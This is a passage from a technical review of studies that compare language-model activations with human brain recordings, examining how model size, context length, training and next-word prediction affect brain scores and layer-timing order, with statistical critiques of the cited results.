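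### What untrained networks gain from combining words

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied the role of context in untrained networks more directly. They built small random networks of several designs, each with two blocks and a width of 1,024. They again selected 128 units, this time from each network's output for the last token of the text, and averaged the results over five sets of random weights.

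Some of the designs combine information across tokens. These include an LSTM, a GRU (a related recurrent network), transformers and a simple average of the token vectors. Two others, a linear network and a multilayer perceptron, transform only the last token. The designs that combine tokens scored higher, although none of the networks had learned anything about English.

A plain average of random word vectors does well here partly because the brain data mostly cover whole sentences. If a person reads "The judge spoke, breaking the silence", a network that uses only the last token has no information about the judge. The average reflects every word in the sentence, although it doesn't capture how the words fit together.

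AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested the components of a single transformer block separately. Attention combined with position encoding scored highest. A transformer that adds a fixed vector for each position scored higher than one with rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating the vectors used in attention. The researchers take this as evidence that combining information over time matters for similarity to the brain.

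A simpler explanation, at least as likely for some of the data, is that these networks mainly encode sentence length and position, as the untrained GPT2-XL did in the analysis by Feghhi and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that access to more than one word raises the score even without training, but it gives little reason to think that untrained networks combine meanings as people do. Part of the gain from a longer input may need no learned knowledge of language, which strengthens the case for using untrained copies in studies of context.

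### Reading times favour shorter contexts

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, tested how context affects models' ability to predict reading behaviour rather than brain activity. They calculated the surprisal of each word in English and Japanese texts and used it to predict how long people looked at the word. Limiting the models' access to earlier words improved the predictions.

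This is probably because a model with full access to the earlier text predicts some words better than readers do. If a name appeared 200 words ago, the model can still use the exact name to give it a high probability when it appears again, while a reader may have forgotten it and slow down. The size of this mismatch depended on the grammatical construction, so people's access to earlier words probably doesn't just fade evenly with distance.

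By contrast, GPT-2's predictions matched people's explicit guesses better when it received more context. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's predictions for upcoming words with people's guesses. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 received two words of context and levelled off at 0.79 with 100 words. People guess deliberately and can use what they remember of the story, whereas eye movements reflect faster processing that may rely more on the last few words.

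Neither result transfers directly to brain scores. Surprisal is a single number per word, so the regression can't correct it if distant text changes it in a way that doesn't match the text's effect on the reader. A layer provides hundreds or thousands of activations, and the regression can assign low weights to those that reflect distant text. A longer context could therefore make surprisal a worse predictor of reading times while making activations a better predictor of brain activity. The finding of Tikochinski and colleagues suggests a limit to this, because the regression can discount distant information only when it is separable from the rest.

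### Testing size and context together

No published study appears to have tested several sizes of one model family at each of several context lengths. Among studies that varied context, Toneva and Wehbe used only the base version of BERT, Caucheteux and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, and the study of ignored speech used one size of Mistral. Studies that compared model sizes have generally applied one context rule to every model. For example, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues gave every model at most 20 words, while Hong and colleagues filled each model's context window.

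Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether the effect of size depends on context length. If a large model makes better use of a detail from 300 words ago, its advantage over a small model should grow as the input gets longer, and studies with 20 words of context would underestimate the benefit of size. But if brain recordings mostly reflect single words and short phrases, longer inputs would add little at any size. Raugel and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they varied size and context separately on the same MEG recordings, using models such as Llama and Mamba for the context comparison.

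## Size and context length tested on the same brain recordings

Raugel and colleagues measured how well each model's activations match brain activity (the brain score). They also tested whether the layers match in order, with early layers resembling the brain's first response to a word and deep layers resembling later activity. Both measures improved with model size and with context length.

### Three listeners and 22 models

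Armeni, Güçlü and colleagues (2022) released the MEG recordings in *A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset to test models of language comprehension*. Three native English speakers each listened to ten Sherlock Holmes stories, one per session, on separate days. They wore casts that kept their heads still under 275 sensors. Each person heard roughly 90,000 words, 18 times as many as in the podcast that Hong and colleagues used, at about 2.5 words a second.

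The 22 models fall into four groups:

| Group | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Mamba-1.4B, RecurrentGemma-9B | Does the order appear in different designs? |
| Pythia | Eight sizes from 14M to 12B | Effect of size |
| Bidirectional | BERT, RoBERTa, Wav2vec2 | Effect of using later words or sounds as well as earlier ones |
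| Largest | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Mixtral-8x7B | Do the gains continue? |

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the number of models as 17, which matches the total for the first two groups alone. Raugel and colleagues reused Llama-3.2 3B and Mamba-1.4B for the context tests.

### How to compute the temporal score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose nine layers, evenly spaced from 10 to 90 per cent of the model's depth, and reduce the activations of each to 50 principal components.
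2. Take the MEG signal at one moment relative to the start of each word, and fit a ridge regression that predicts a layer's 50 components from the sensors.
3. Correlate the predicted components with the actual ones on held-out words. Repeat this for every moment from 2.5 seconds before the word starts to 3 seconds after, which gives each layer a curve of brain scores over time.
4. Divide each curve by its own maximum, find the times at which it is at least 95 per cent of that maximum, and average them. The result is the layer's peak time.
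5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the nine peak times and the nine layers' relative depths.

The main analysis covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, though the order also appeared when the researchers included all words.

Predicting model activations from brain recordings avoids the main problem with comparing models that have different numbers of features, but reducing the activations to 50 components still affects the models unequally. Fifty components probably keep most of the variation in Pythia-14M's 128 activations per layer, but may keep a smaller share of the variation in Pythia-12B's 5,120.

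The temporal score measures how regular the order of the layers' peaks is, but not how much time separates the first layer from the last. A model whose nine layers peak at 300, 310, 320 milliseconds and so on up to 380 scores 1. A model whose layers peak 50 milliseconds apart also scores 1, because a correlation ignores scale. A single layer can also change the score substantially. If the deepest layer in the first example peaked at 300 milliseconds instead of 380, the score would fall from 1 to 0.50.

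Errors in locating the peaks lower the score too. If the true peak times rise in a straight line with depth, the expected score is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_{true}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{true}^2 + \sigma_{error}^2}}$$

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true peak times and σ_error that of the errors. A score of 0.44 means that the true spread is about half the size of the errors, and a score of 0.96 means that it is about 3.4 times their size. A model can move from the first score to the second because its layers spread out in time, or because its curves become less noisy and the peaks are easier to find. A higher brain score usually makes a peak easier to find, so the two measures aren't fully independent. Across all the models and context lengths, Raugel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between them.

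### The order appears in most models, but its cause is uncertain

All nine models in the main comparison had significant temporal scores at the default context length of 50 words. GPT2-XL had the lowest, at 0.85. Raugel and colleagues also report an overall score of 0.99, which they calculated after averaging the peak times over the nine models. Averaging removes much of the error, so the 0.99 is weak evidence of how a typical model scores. Untrained versions of the models had low brain scores and showed no such temporal order, so the layered design alone does not produce it.

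An earlier study of the podcast recordings had found the same kind of order with electrodes on the brain's surface. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, predicted brain activity from each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers and correlated each layer's depth with the time when its predictions scored highest. In their main analysis, which used words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, the correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. There was no clear order in the middle superior temporal gyrus, close to early auditory cortex. In the temporal pole, the first layer's score peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer's about 400 milliseconds after.

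Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains share a "computational path" as well as similar representations. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to predict the next word represents mostly the current word in its early layers and increasingly the next word in its deep ones. The listener hears the next word about 400 milliseconds later, so deep layers would match later brain activity even if the brain performed no similar sequence of computations.

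Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this idea by building 10,000 sets of artificial layers, which blended GPT2-XL's first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the artificial ones. This rules out a simple blend of two words, but not a more complicated shift from one word to the next. The same control would be worth running on the MEG data.

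Dependencies between neighbouring words are a known problem in these recordings. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* used the same MEG dataset and reached the conclusion in its title. If one word makes another likely, brain activity from before the second word can help predict that word's vector even if the listener anticipated nothing. The same dependencies continue after a word begins, so they could also affect the peak times used in the temporal score.

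The 95 per cent rule in step 4 could also create some order by itself. Suppose two layers both peak at 400 milliseconds, after a 100-millisecond rise and before a steady one-second fall. The first layer's score rises from 0 to 0.10. The second layer's score rises from 0.10 to 0.20, because that layer also contains slowly changing information about the story, which the MEG signal can predict equally well at any moment. The first score stays within 5 per cent of its maximum from 395 to 450 milliseconds, so the rule gives a peak time of about 423. The second stays within 5 per cent of its maximum from 390 to 500, so the rule gives 445. If deeper layers contain more slowly changing information, they will appear to peak later even when they don't. Goldstein and colleagues still found the order when they used the single highest moment instead, so this effect can't be the whole explanation, but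 it could inflate the scores for long contexts in particular.

### The order becomes clearer in larger Pythia models

Raugel and colleagues gave all eight Pythia models 50 words of context. The temporal score rose from 0.44 for the 14M model, which was not significant, to 0.96 for the 12B model. The correlation between the temporal score and the logarithm of model size was 0.87. The brain score followed a similar trend, and both measures levelled off among the largest models.

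The rise in brain score helps answer the feature-count question, because a wider model gives this regression no extra predictors. A larger model would score lower if its main components contained more information that the brain signal lacks.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B did not do much better than Llama-3.2 3B. Raugel and colleagues describe this as saturation beyond 70 billion parameters, but they tested nothing larger, and the gains in their comparison seem to have mostly stopped far below that size. The plateau in the temporal score is partly unavoidable, because the score cannot exceed 1 and Pythia-12B had already reached 0.96. The plateau in the brain score is more informative because that score was not close to its mathematical maximum, although noise in the MEG signal may have lowered the maximum it could reach.

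Depth varies along with size in the Pythia family, although the researchers say that only size varies. The difference in depth is a problem for a measure based on layers. The 14M, 31M and 70M models have only six layers each, too few to supply nine different layers. Even if the researchers counted the embeddings as an extra layer, at least two of the nine points for each of these models must repeat another point or mix two layers.

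Repeated points add no information, so the p-value for a six-layer model is less reliable than it looks. A shallow model may also score low because it has fewer stages to put in order. Two comparisons within the family could separate depth from size. The three smallest models have the same depth, so depth could not explain a rise in temporal score from 14M to 70M. The 410M model is deeper than the 1B model, so it should score higher if depth matters most.

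GPT2-XL's low score is also hard to explain by size, because Llama-3.2 1B and Mamba-1.4B are slightly smaller and both scored higher. Raugel and colleagues point out that GPT2-XL is smaller than other models it was compared with and has an older design. Differences in design or training text seem more likely to be responsible than size.

### Most of the gain from context comes within 50 words

For the context experiment, Raugel and colleagues used Llama-3.2 3B throughout and changed only the number of words they gave it, so the problem with shallow models does not arise. The temporal score rose from 0.19, which was not significant, with one word (which the researchers treat as no context) to 0.93 with 1,000 words. Across six context lengths, the temporal score correlated with the logarithm of context length at 0.81, and the brain score showed a similar but weaker trend.

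The low score with one word makes sense because, without earlier text, a model's layers can represent only the word itself and what usually follows it. The layers may then peak at nearly the same time, so small errors would determine their order. The score may also improve over the first few words partly because the input becomes less unusual for the model.

The gains slowed considerably after about 50 words. Llama-3.2 3B was one of the nine models in the main comparison, where the lowest score at 50 words was 0.85, so it scored at least 0.85 at that length. Its temporal score therefore rose by at least 0.66 from 1 to 50 words, and by at most 0.08 from 50 to 1,000 words.

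This agrees with most of the earlier context experiments, in which the clearest gains came from the first few dozen words. It fits less well with the finding by Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues that long inputs made predictions of fMRI activity worse. If a long input had filled Llama's activations with details that listeners had forgotten, those activations should have become harder to predict from the brain and the brain score should have fallen, but it tended to rise. However, the reduction to 50 components may have removed many of those details, and the two studies used different recording methods and predicted in opposite directions.

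*Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) also predicted a model's activations from brain recordings, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. It trained a separate decoder for each layer of a language model to identify the word a person was reading. The finding in its title, that deep layers expose passage-level context, fits the idea that deep layers differ from early ones largely because they contain more information from the preceding text.

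### Recurrent models show the order, but bidirectional ones do not

Mamba-1.4B is a state-space model, a type of recurrent model. Unlike a transformer, it compresses earlier text into a fixed-size hidden state, which it updates with each token. Raugel and colleagues found that Mamba's temporal and brain scores also rose with the logarithm of context length. Its temporal score kept improving modestly even with very long inputs. RecurrentGemma-9B, which also relies on recurrence, showed the order as well.

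A compressed record of the earlier text and a complete one gave similar results, so the benefit of context doesn't depend on looking up exact wording. This somewhat supports the view that the brain keeps a compressed record of a story, but the experiment can't show which kind of record is closer to what the brain does.

BERT and RoBERTa process each word using the words on both sides of it, and Wav2vec2 does something similar with sound. Their brain scores were comparable to those of the larger, newer models, but their temporal scores were much lower and not significant. A model can therefore contain information that is easy to predict from brain activity even if its layers don't follow the order of the brain's response.

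Raugel and colleagues attribute the low scores of BERT and RoBERTa to their use of later context, which a listener doesn't have. That is plausible, but these models also differ from the others in size and training. Their standard versions have at most a few hundred million parameters, and small Pythia models also had weak temporal scores. BERT and RoBERTa also learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. If the order in other models comes from a shift towards the next word in deep layers, BERT and RoBERTa should lack it because of this training alone. A fairer test would compare two models of the same size and training text, only one of which can see later words.

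### Does size or context matter more?

Judging by the average rise in temporal score per tenfold increase, context length has a larger effect than model size. The score rises from 0.44 to 0.96 between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, which is about 2.9 tenfold increases, or 0.18 for each. It rises from 0.19 to 0.93 between 1 and 1,000 words of context, which is three tenfold increases, or 0.25 for each.

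But equal differences between correlations don't represent equal improvements, because correlations can't exceed 1. Fisher's transformation corrects for this by stretching the scale near its ends:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 0.40 to 0.46 adds 0.07 to *z*, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.96 adds 0.47. On this scale, the Pythia models go from 0.47 to 1.95 and the Llama model from 0.19 to 1.66, so the total gain is 1.47 in both cases. The advantage of context disappears:

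| | Size, all parameters | Size, without embeddings | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 14 million to 11.8 billion | 1.2 million to 11.3 billion | 1 to 1,000 words |
| Tenfold steps | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Rise in temporal score per step | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Rise in Fisher's *z* per step | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The middle column uses the measure of size that Biderman and colleagues recommend. With this measure, context is ahead again on both scales, although the models and recordings are the same.

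None of these rankings is conclusive. The experiments used different models, so a Pythia model might gain more or less from context than Llama-3.2 3B did. Both curves also flatten, so the average rise depends on where the range begins and ends. If the context experiment had started at 50 words, its rise per step would have been at most 0.06 instead of 0.25. If the size experiment had started at 1 billion parameters, its rise per step would probably have been much lower too. Parameters and words also have no common unit, so a tenfold increase in one can't be treated as equivalent to a tenfold increase in the other.

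Testing all eight Pythia model sizes at all six context lengths on the same recordings would be more informative. This is possible because the models' 2,048-token context window is enough for about 1,000 English words.

### How uncertain are these results?

The correlation of 0.81 between context length and temporal score is based on only six points. Fisher's transformation gives a *z* of 1.127, with a standard error of 1/√(6 − 3), or 0.577. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *z* is therefore −0.005 to 2.259, which corresponds to correlations between about 0 and 0.98. The data are compatible with almost any positive correlation. With six points, a correlation must reach 0.811 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this result is at the threshold.

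The same method gives wide intervals for most of the other results:

| Result | Estimate | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of temporal score with log size | 0.87 | 8 sizes | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| Correlation of temporal score with log context length | 0.81 | 6 lengths | 0.00 to 0.98 |
| Temporal score, Pythia-14M | 0.44 | 9 layers | −0.32 to 0.85 |
| Temporal score, Pythia-12B | 0.96 | 9 layers | 0.82 to 0.99 |
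| Temporal score, Llama-3.2 3B, 1 word | 0.19 | 9 layers | −0.54 to 0.76 |
| Temporal score, Llama-3.2 3B, 1,000 words | 0.93 | 9 layers | 0.70 to 0.99 |

The smallest and largest Pythia models still differ by about 2.5 standard errors, as do 1 and 1,000 words of context for Llama, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference. The two effects are 0.50 and 0.49 per tenfold step, each with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

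Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats the points as independent, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the smallest models have fewer than nine layers. With six independent points instead of nine, the interval for Pythia-14M would run from −0.58 to 0.92. Each Pythia size also comes from a single training run.

Having only three listeners also limits the conclusions. Raugel and colleagues averaged over the three to reduce noise, though they found similar patterns in each person separately. Ten hours of recordings per person helps to measure an individual's response precisely, but Armeni and colleagues warn that the dataset is not well suited to conclusions about people in general. They recommend using it to develop hypotheses and then testing these on a larger group. MEG also combines signals from many parts of the brain, so the order could arise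 within one region, as it did in the electrode data, or because different regions respond at different times.

### Best time lag and temporal score measure different things

Hong and colleagues took the best layer for each electrode and found that the time when its score peaked did not depend on model size. This does not necessarily conflict with the rise in the temporal score from 0.44 to 0.96, because that score compares the peaks of nine layers, including those that match the brain poorly.

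Both findings can be correct. For example, all the layers of a small model might peak near 400 milliseconds, in no particular order, while the layers of a larger model peak in sequence from 300 to 500 milliseconds, with the best layer still peaking at 400. The best time lag would be the same for both models, but the temporal score would rise from around 0 to 1.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on which layers match the brain best. Raugel and colleagues report the highest brain scores about 60 per cent of the way through their models. Hong and colleagues found that most electrodes best matched the first quarter of the largest GPT-Neo model. If the later layers specialise in predicting the next token, as Hong and colleagues suggest, most of the nine layers in a temporal score for such a model would be these specialised layers. A clear order among the nine could then reflect a shift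 towards predicting the next word more than a resemblance to the stages of human comprehension.

The order over time also differs from the order across brain regions. Hong and colleagues found the order across regions to be clearer in small models than in large ones. In fMRI recordings, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found no consistent progression from early layers matching sensory areas to deep layers matching higher areas. The researchers acknowledge that MEG and ECoG may detect effects that the slow fMRI signal blurs.

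Goldstein and colleagues have already measured the order of layers in the public podcast recordings for GPT2-XL and Llama 2. Applying the same analysis to the four GPT-Neo models, with the same recordings, would show directly whether the order becomes clearer with model size in data where the best time lag stays the same.

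## Next-token accuracy as an explanation of brain similarity

Larger models usually predict text better than smaller ones, and any model usually predicts better when it receives more preceding text. Brain scores also tend to rise with model size and context length. Size and context may make models more similar to the brain only because they improve next-word prediction.

The claim that next-token accuracy explains a model's similarity to the brain is different from the claim that the brain predicts upcoming words. The brain could predict words even if a model's accuracy had little to do with its brain score. Accuracy and brain score could also rise together for some other reason, without any prediction in the brain.

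### The correlation across 43 models

The idea owes much of its influence to *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models on the Pereira, Fedorenko and Blank recordings. To measure prediction, the researchers left each model's weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles from the model's last-layer activations. Models that predicted better tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), and GPT2-XL came first on both measures.

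The researchers also tested the models on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on these tasks did not correlate with brain scores. They concluded that the brain's language system is probably optimised for prediction, which helps it extract meaning efficiently.

A correlation of 0.44 means that differences in prediction account for about 19 per cent of the variance in brain scores. With 43 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.65. The correlation was significant for the Pereira and Blank data but not for the Fedorenko data. It held within each broad class of models, so it isn't due only to differences between old and new designs.

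The number of features could explain some of the correlation between prediction performance and brain scores. Both measures come from a linear readout of a model's activations, and a wider model gives both readouts more features. When Schrimpf and colleagues trained the same kind of prediction readout on untrained models, prediction performance followed a pattern similar to that of the brain scores. The problem with random data splits, described earlier, also affects these brain scores.

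### What to expect if prediction is the common cause

If size raises the brain score only by improving prediction, two models with the same accuracy should have the same brain score whatever their sizes. Researchers can test this with a partial correlation, which measures the relation between size and brain score after removing what accuracy explains:

$$r_{SB \cdot A} = \frac{r_{SB} - r_{SA}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SA}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

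Here *S* is the logarithm of model size, *B* the brain score and *A* the accuracy. The result should be close to zero if accuracy fully explains the effect of size.

Larger models usually predict words more accurately. Lin and colleagues note that this was true of the models they compared, so either size or accuracy could be responsible for a trend in brain similarity. If the two correlate at 0.96, the uncertainty about the separate effect of each is about 3.6 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation that high, eight or even 25 models are too few to separate the two effects.

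Comparing snapshots from training could avoid this problem. An early snapshot of a large Pythia model might have the same perplexity as the finished version of a much smaller one. If next-token accuracy explains brain similarity, their brain scores should match. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored 34 snapshots of each of eight models of different sizes, but they do not report this comparison.

Two results from released models count against a strict version of the idea that next-token accuracy explains brain similarity. Hong and colleagues found that perplexity kept improving after brain scores had levelled off. In Gao and colleagues' data, the brain score rose by a quarter from LLaMA 7B to 65B, while the prediction loss barely changed.

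### Accuracy tracks the effect of context, but not clearly that of size

Raugel and colleagues tested the idea on their MEG recordings. They measured how often a model's three most probable guesses included the true next token of the audiobooks, and compared this top-3 accuracy with the temporal score.

As Llama-3-8B was given more context, its accuracy and temporal score rose together (p = 0.01). If this test used six context lengths, as the main context experiment did, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. But we should expect a high correlation here even without a causal link. Accuracy usually improves quickly over the first few dozen words and then more slowly, as the temporal score did. Many other quantities would follow a similar curve, including how well a person understands a passage as they hear more of it.

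Across the Pythia models, accuracy did not correlate significantly with the temporal score. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were only eight models. The smallest correlation that reaches significance at the 5 per cent level is

$$r_{crit} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}} = \frac{2.447}{\sqrt{2.447^2 + 6}} \approx 0.71$$

where *n* is the number of models and *t* is the threshold from the *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom. If the true correlation were 0.7, a study with eight models would miss it about half the time. If it were 0.5, the study would miss it about three times out of four.

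The logarithm of model size did correlate significantly with the temporal score in these models (r = 0.87), but this isn't enough to conclude that size matters in a way that accuracy doesn't. If accuracy rose with every step in size, the eight models would be in the same order on both measures, and their rank correlations with the temporal score would be identical. The difference between the two results could then come only from how far apart the models are on each scale.

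Top-3 accuracy is also a cruder measure than perplexity, and using perplexity might have given a different result. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether size and context affect brain similarity directly or through linguistic performance.

### Differences among models of about 7 billion parameters

Comparing models of similar size largely separates the effect of ability from the effect of size. In *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain*, Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) used 12 models with about 7 billion parameters each. They recorded from electrodes in eight surgical patients who listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and dialogue, and analysed 707 electrodes that responded to speech. They reduced every layer to 500 components, so every model had the same number of predictors.

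The models' brain scores correlated at 0.92 with their average performance on tests of reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.98, so the relation is strong even though there were only 12 models. Something other than parameter count or feature count must explain most of the differences in their brain scores.

It is less clear that next-token accuracy explains the similarity, because Mischler and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks instead. A model trained on more or better text will usually predict better, do better on benchmarks and contain more information about language. The worst performer, Galactica, also had unusual training text, largely scientific papers. A useful follow-up would measure each model's perplexity on the stories the patients heard and check whether it explains the brain scores better than the benchmarks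 do.

Mischler and colleagues also found that better models reached their best brain scores in earlier layers (r = −0.81). Hong and colleagues had found a similar shift as models got larger. Since the shift also appears among models of nearly equal size, it may depend more on a model's ability than on its number of parameters.

In the better models, the layer that best matched an electrode got deeper more steadily as the electrode's distance from primary auditory cortex increased (r = 0.79). The researchers varied the models' context from 1 to 100 tokens, and this relation was significant only with 50 or more. Extra context also raised brain scores more in the inferior frontal gyrus than in auditory areas.

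These results seem to conflict with those of Schrimpf and colleagues, who found no link between brain scores and performance on the GLUE tasks. However, the two studies measured ability differently. A linear classifier on a frozen last layer may be a poor test of whether a model can judge how two sentences are related. If so, GLUE scores would be a weak measure of the model's real ability.

### Most of the rise in brain score happens early in training

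Snapshots of a model taken during training show how its prediction and brain scores change while its design and width stay the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the brain scores of Pythia models hardly differed from those of untrained models during the first 128 million tokens of training. The scores then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or fell over the rest of the roughly 300 billion tokens. The pattern was similar at every model size.

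As a control, the researchers tested how well three of the models predicted activity in the primary visual cortex of people reading the Pereira sentences. Those scores stayed flat throughout training, so learning to predict text did not make the activations better predictors of every brain signal.

During about the first 2 billion tokens of training, brain scores rose as prediction loss fell, and the two were strongly correlated. The correlation weakened later, partly because brain scores had become nearly constant, so their remaining changes were mostly noise and couldn't correlate strongly with anything. The plateau is better evidence than the weaker correlation that prediction doesn't fully explain brain similarity, because the models kept improving at prediction without gaining in brain score.

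The plateau could still come from the recordings. Sentence position, sentence length and single words explain most of the scores on the two datasets that dominate the average. A model might learn to represent these within a few billion tokens, after which its score would rise little, even if further training made it more similar to the brain in ways that longer recordings could detect.

### Grammar and world knowledge

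AlKhamissi and colleagues also asked which abilities develop alongside the brain score. They measured knowledge of grammar with two benchmarks. One, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs each, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They measured world knowledge and reasoning with six others, which include science questions and everyday physical problems.

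Grammar scores levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, close to where the brain scores peaked, while scores for knowledge and reasoning kept rising. Grammar therefore predicted the brain score better than knowledge and reasoning did over the course of training (p < 0.002). The researchers compared the predictions in ten cross-validation folds. The smallest p-value their test can give with ten pairs is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.00195, so grammar must have done better in all ten folds. But the folds come from the same training runs and share most of their data, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

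AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that grammatical ability drives the similarity to the language network. The evidence doesn't establish this, because anything that a model learns in its first few billion tokens and then stops improving on would show the same pattern. The brain score also began to rise before the grammar scores did, which fits poorly with their conclusion. They suggest that the benchmarks register an ability only once a model passes a threshold, which could hide gradual improvement. That is plausible, and measuring the difference in probability between the two sentences could test it.

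They repeated the analysis with SmolLM2-360M, which was trained on far more text:

| Training tokens | Normalised brain score | Grammar accuracy | Knowledge and reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 1 trillion | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 2 trillion | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 3 trillion | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 trillion | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Sixteen times as much training changed the brain score very little. The score varied between 0.47 and 0.54 across the snapshots without a clear trend, which suggests that a difference of up to roughly 0.07 between two models may not mean much.

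The last column is less reliable. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two of the six benchmarks, have identical or nearly identical scores at most snapshots, although ARC-Challenge consists of much harder questions. This suggests an error in the published figures.

### How much text does a model need?

Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, asked whether models need far more text than children do. They trained four GPT-2 models of the same size on 1 million to 1 billion words and scored them on the Pereira data. The model trained on 100 million words predicted the brain recordings almost as well as any model they tested. By one estimate, a child hears 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten.

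Better next-token prediction was also associated with higher brain scores. This fits the findings of AlKhamissi and colleagues if brain scores rise at first as prediction improves and then level off.

The amount of text in the training set is not the amount that the model processed, because the researchers went through the smaller sets many times:

| Words in the training set | Training steps | Tokens processed |
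|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 131 million |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 262 million |
| 100 million | 14,250 | 1.87 billion |
| 1 billion | 310,000 | 40.6 billion |

The last figure is the number of steps multiplied by the 131,072 tokens in each step (the paper gives 60.9 billion). The model trained on 100 million words processed nearly 2 billion tokens, the point at which Pythia's brain scores approached their peak. The two studies' estimates of the amount of training needed are therefore quite close. The studies offer less support for a comparison with children, who don't hear the same 100 million words more than ten times.

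In a second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues followed one GPT-2 model through training on a corpus of 9 billion tokens, and they report that a realistic amount of text was nearly enough there too. If they mean their snapshot at about 105 million tokens, the result is hard to reconcile with the Pythia models, which had barely improved by 128 million. The number of training steps may explain the difference. The GPT-2 model had taken 200 steps by then, whereas a Pythia model takes only about 60 to process 128 million tokens.

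"Nearly as well" should also be read with some caution. The researchers compared each model with a fully trained GPT-2 using a statistical test meant for two separate groups of people, but the same people supplied both sets of scores. A paired test would detect smaller differences, so a non-significant result here doesn't mean the scores were equal.

### Predictable and surprising words

If prediction explains the similarity, the match between model and brain might be better for words that are predictable from context. Raugel and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to calculate the probability of each of about 270,000 words and divided them by probability into four equal groups. The temporal score was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter and 0.83 for the most surprising. They found no significant difference in the order of the layers' peaks (p = 0.61) and concluded that predictability alone does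 not explain the order.

The test could have detected only a large difference. It correlates the depth of nine layers with the change in their peak times, and a p-value of 0.61 corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2. The confidence interval around a correlation of 0.2 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The analysis with 19 layers gave the same result, but neighbouring layers are so similar that the extra ten add little independent information.

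Another problem is that the test sorts words by their own predictability, although a model computes its activations for a word after receiving it and uses them to predict the next word. In "the boat reached the bank slowly", the activations for "bank" help to predict "slowly". Sorting by how predictable "bank" was therefore doesn't separate activations that led to good predictions from those that led to bad ones. Sorting by the predictability of the next word would be a more direct test.

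The result shows that the order can appear even when a listener has not anticipated the word. This is useful evidence about the brain, but it doesn't settle whether models with higher next-token accuracy are more similar to the brain.

### Attempts to hold prediction constant

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to remove the effect of prediction statistically. They used three small GPT-2 models and the fMRI recordings of the *Harry Potter* chapter described earlier. They changed the models' performance by training them further on other parts of the chapter and by scrambling the word order in each 20-word input.

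Scrambling leaves the individual words in place but disrupts what they mean together, and it also makes the next word harder to predict. Merlin and Toneva therefore chose a version of the further-trained model whose prediction suffered about as much from scrambling as the original model's did. If prediction were the whole explanation, scrambling should also lower both models' brain scores equally. Some made-up numbers show how the comparison works:

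| Model | Prediction loss, normal order | Prediction loss, scrambled | Brain score, normal order | Brain score, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Further trained | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.110 | 0.075 |

Scrambling raises the loss by 1.0 in both models, but it lowers the brain score by 0.020 in the original and by 0.035 in the further-trained one. If equal changes in loss always produce equal changes in brain score, the extra drop of 0.015 can't come from prediction.

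Merlin and Toneva found a positive remainder of this kind in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus for all three models. They suggest that it reflects information carried by several words together. But the results varied a lot between people, and they acknowledge that statistical significance was hard to reach with eight participants. The effect also shrank as model size increased, perhaps because a larger model learns little from a single chapter.

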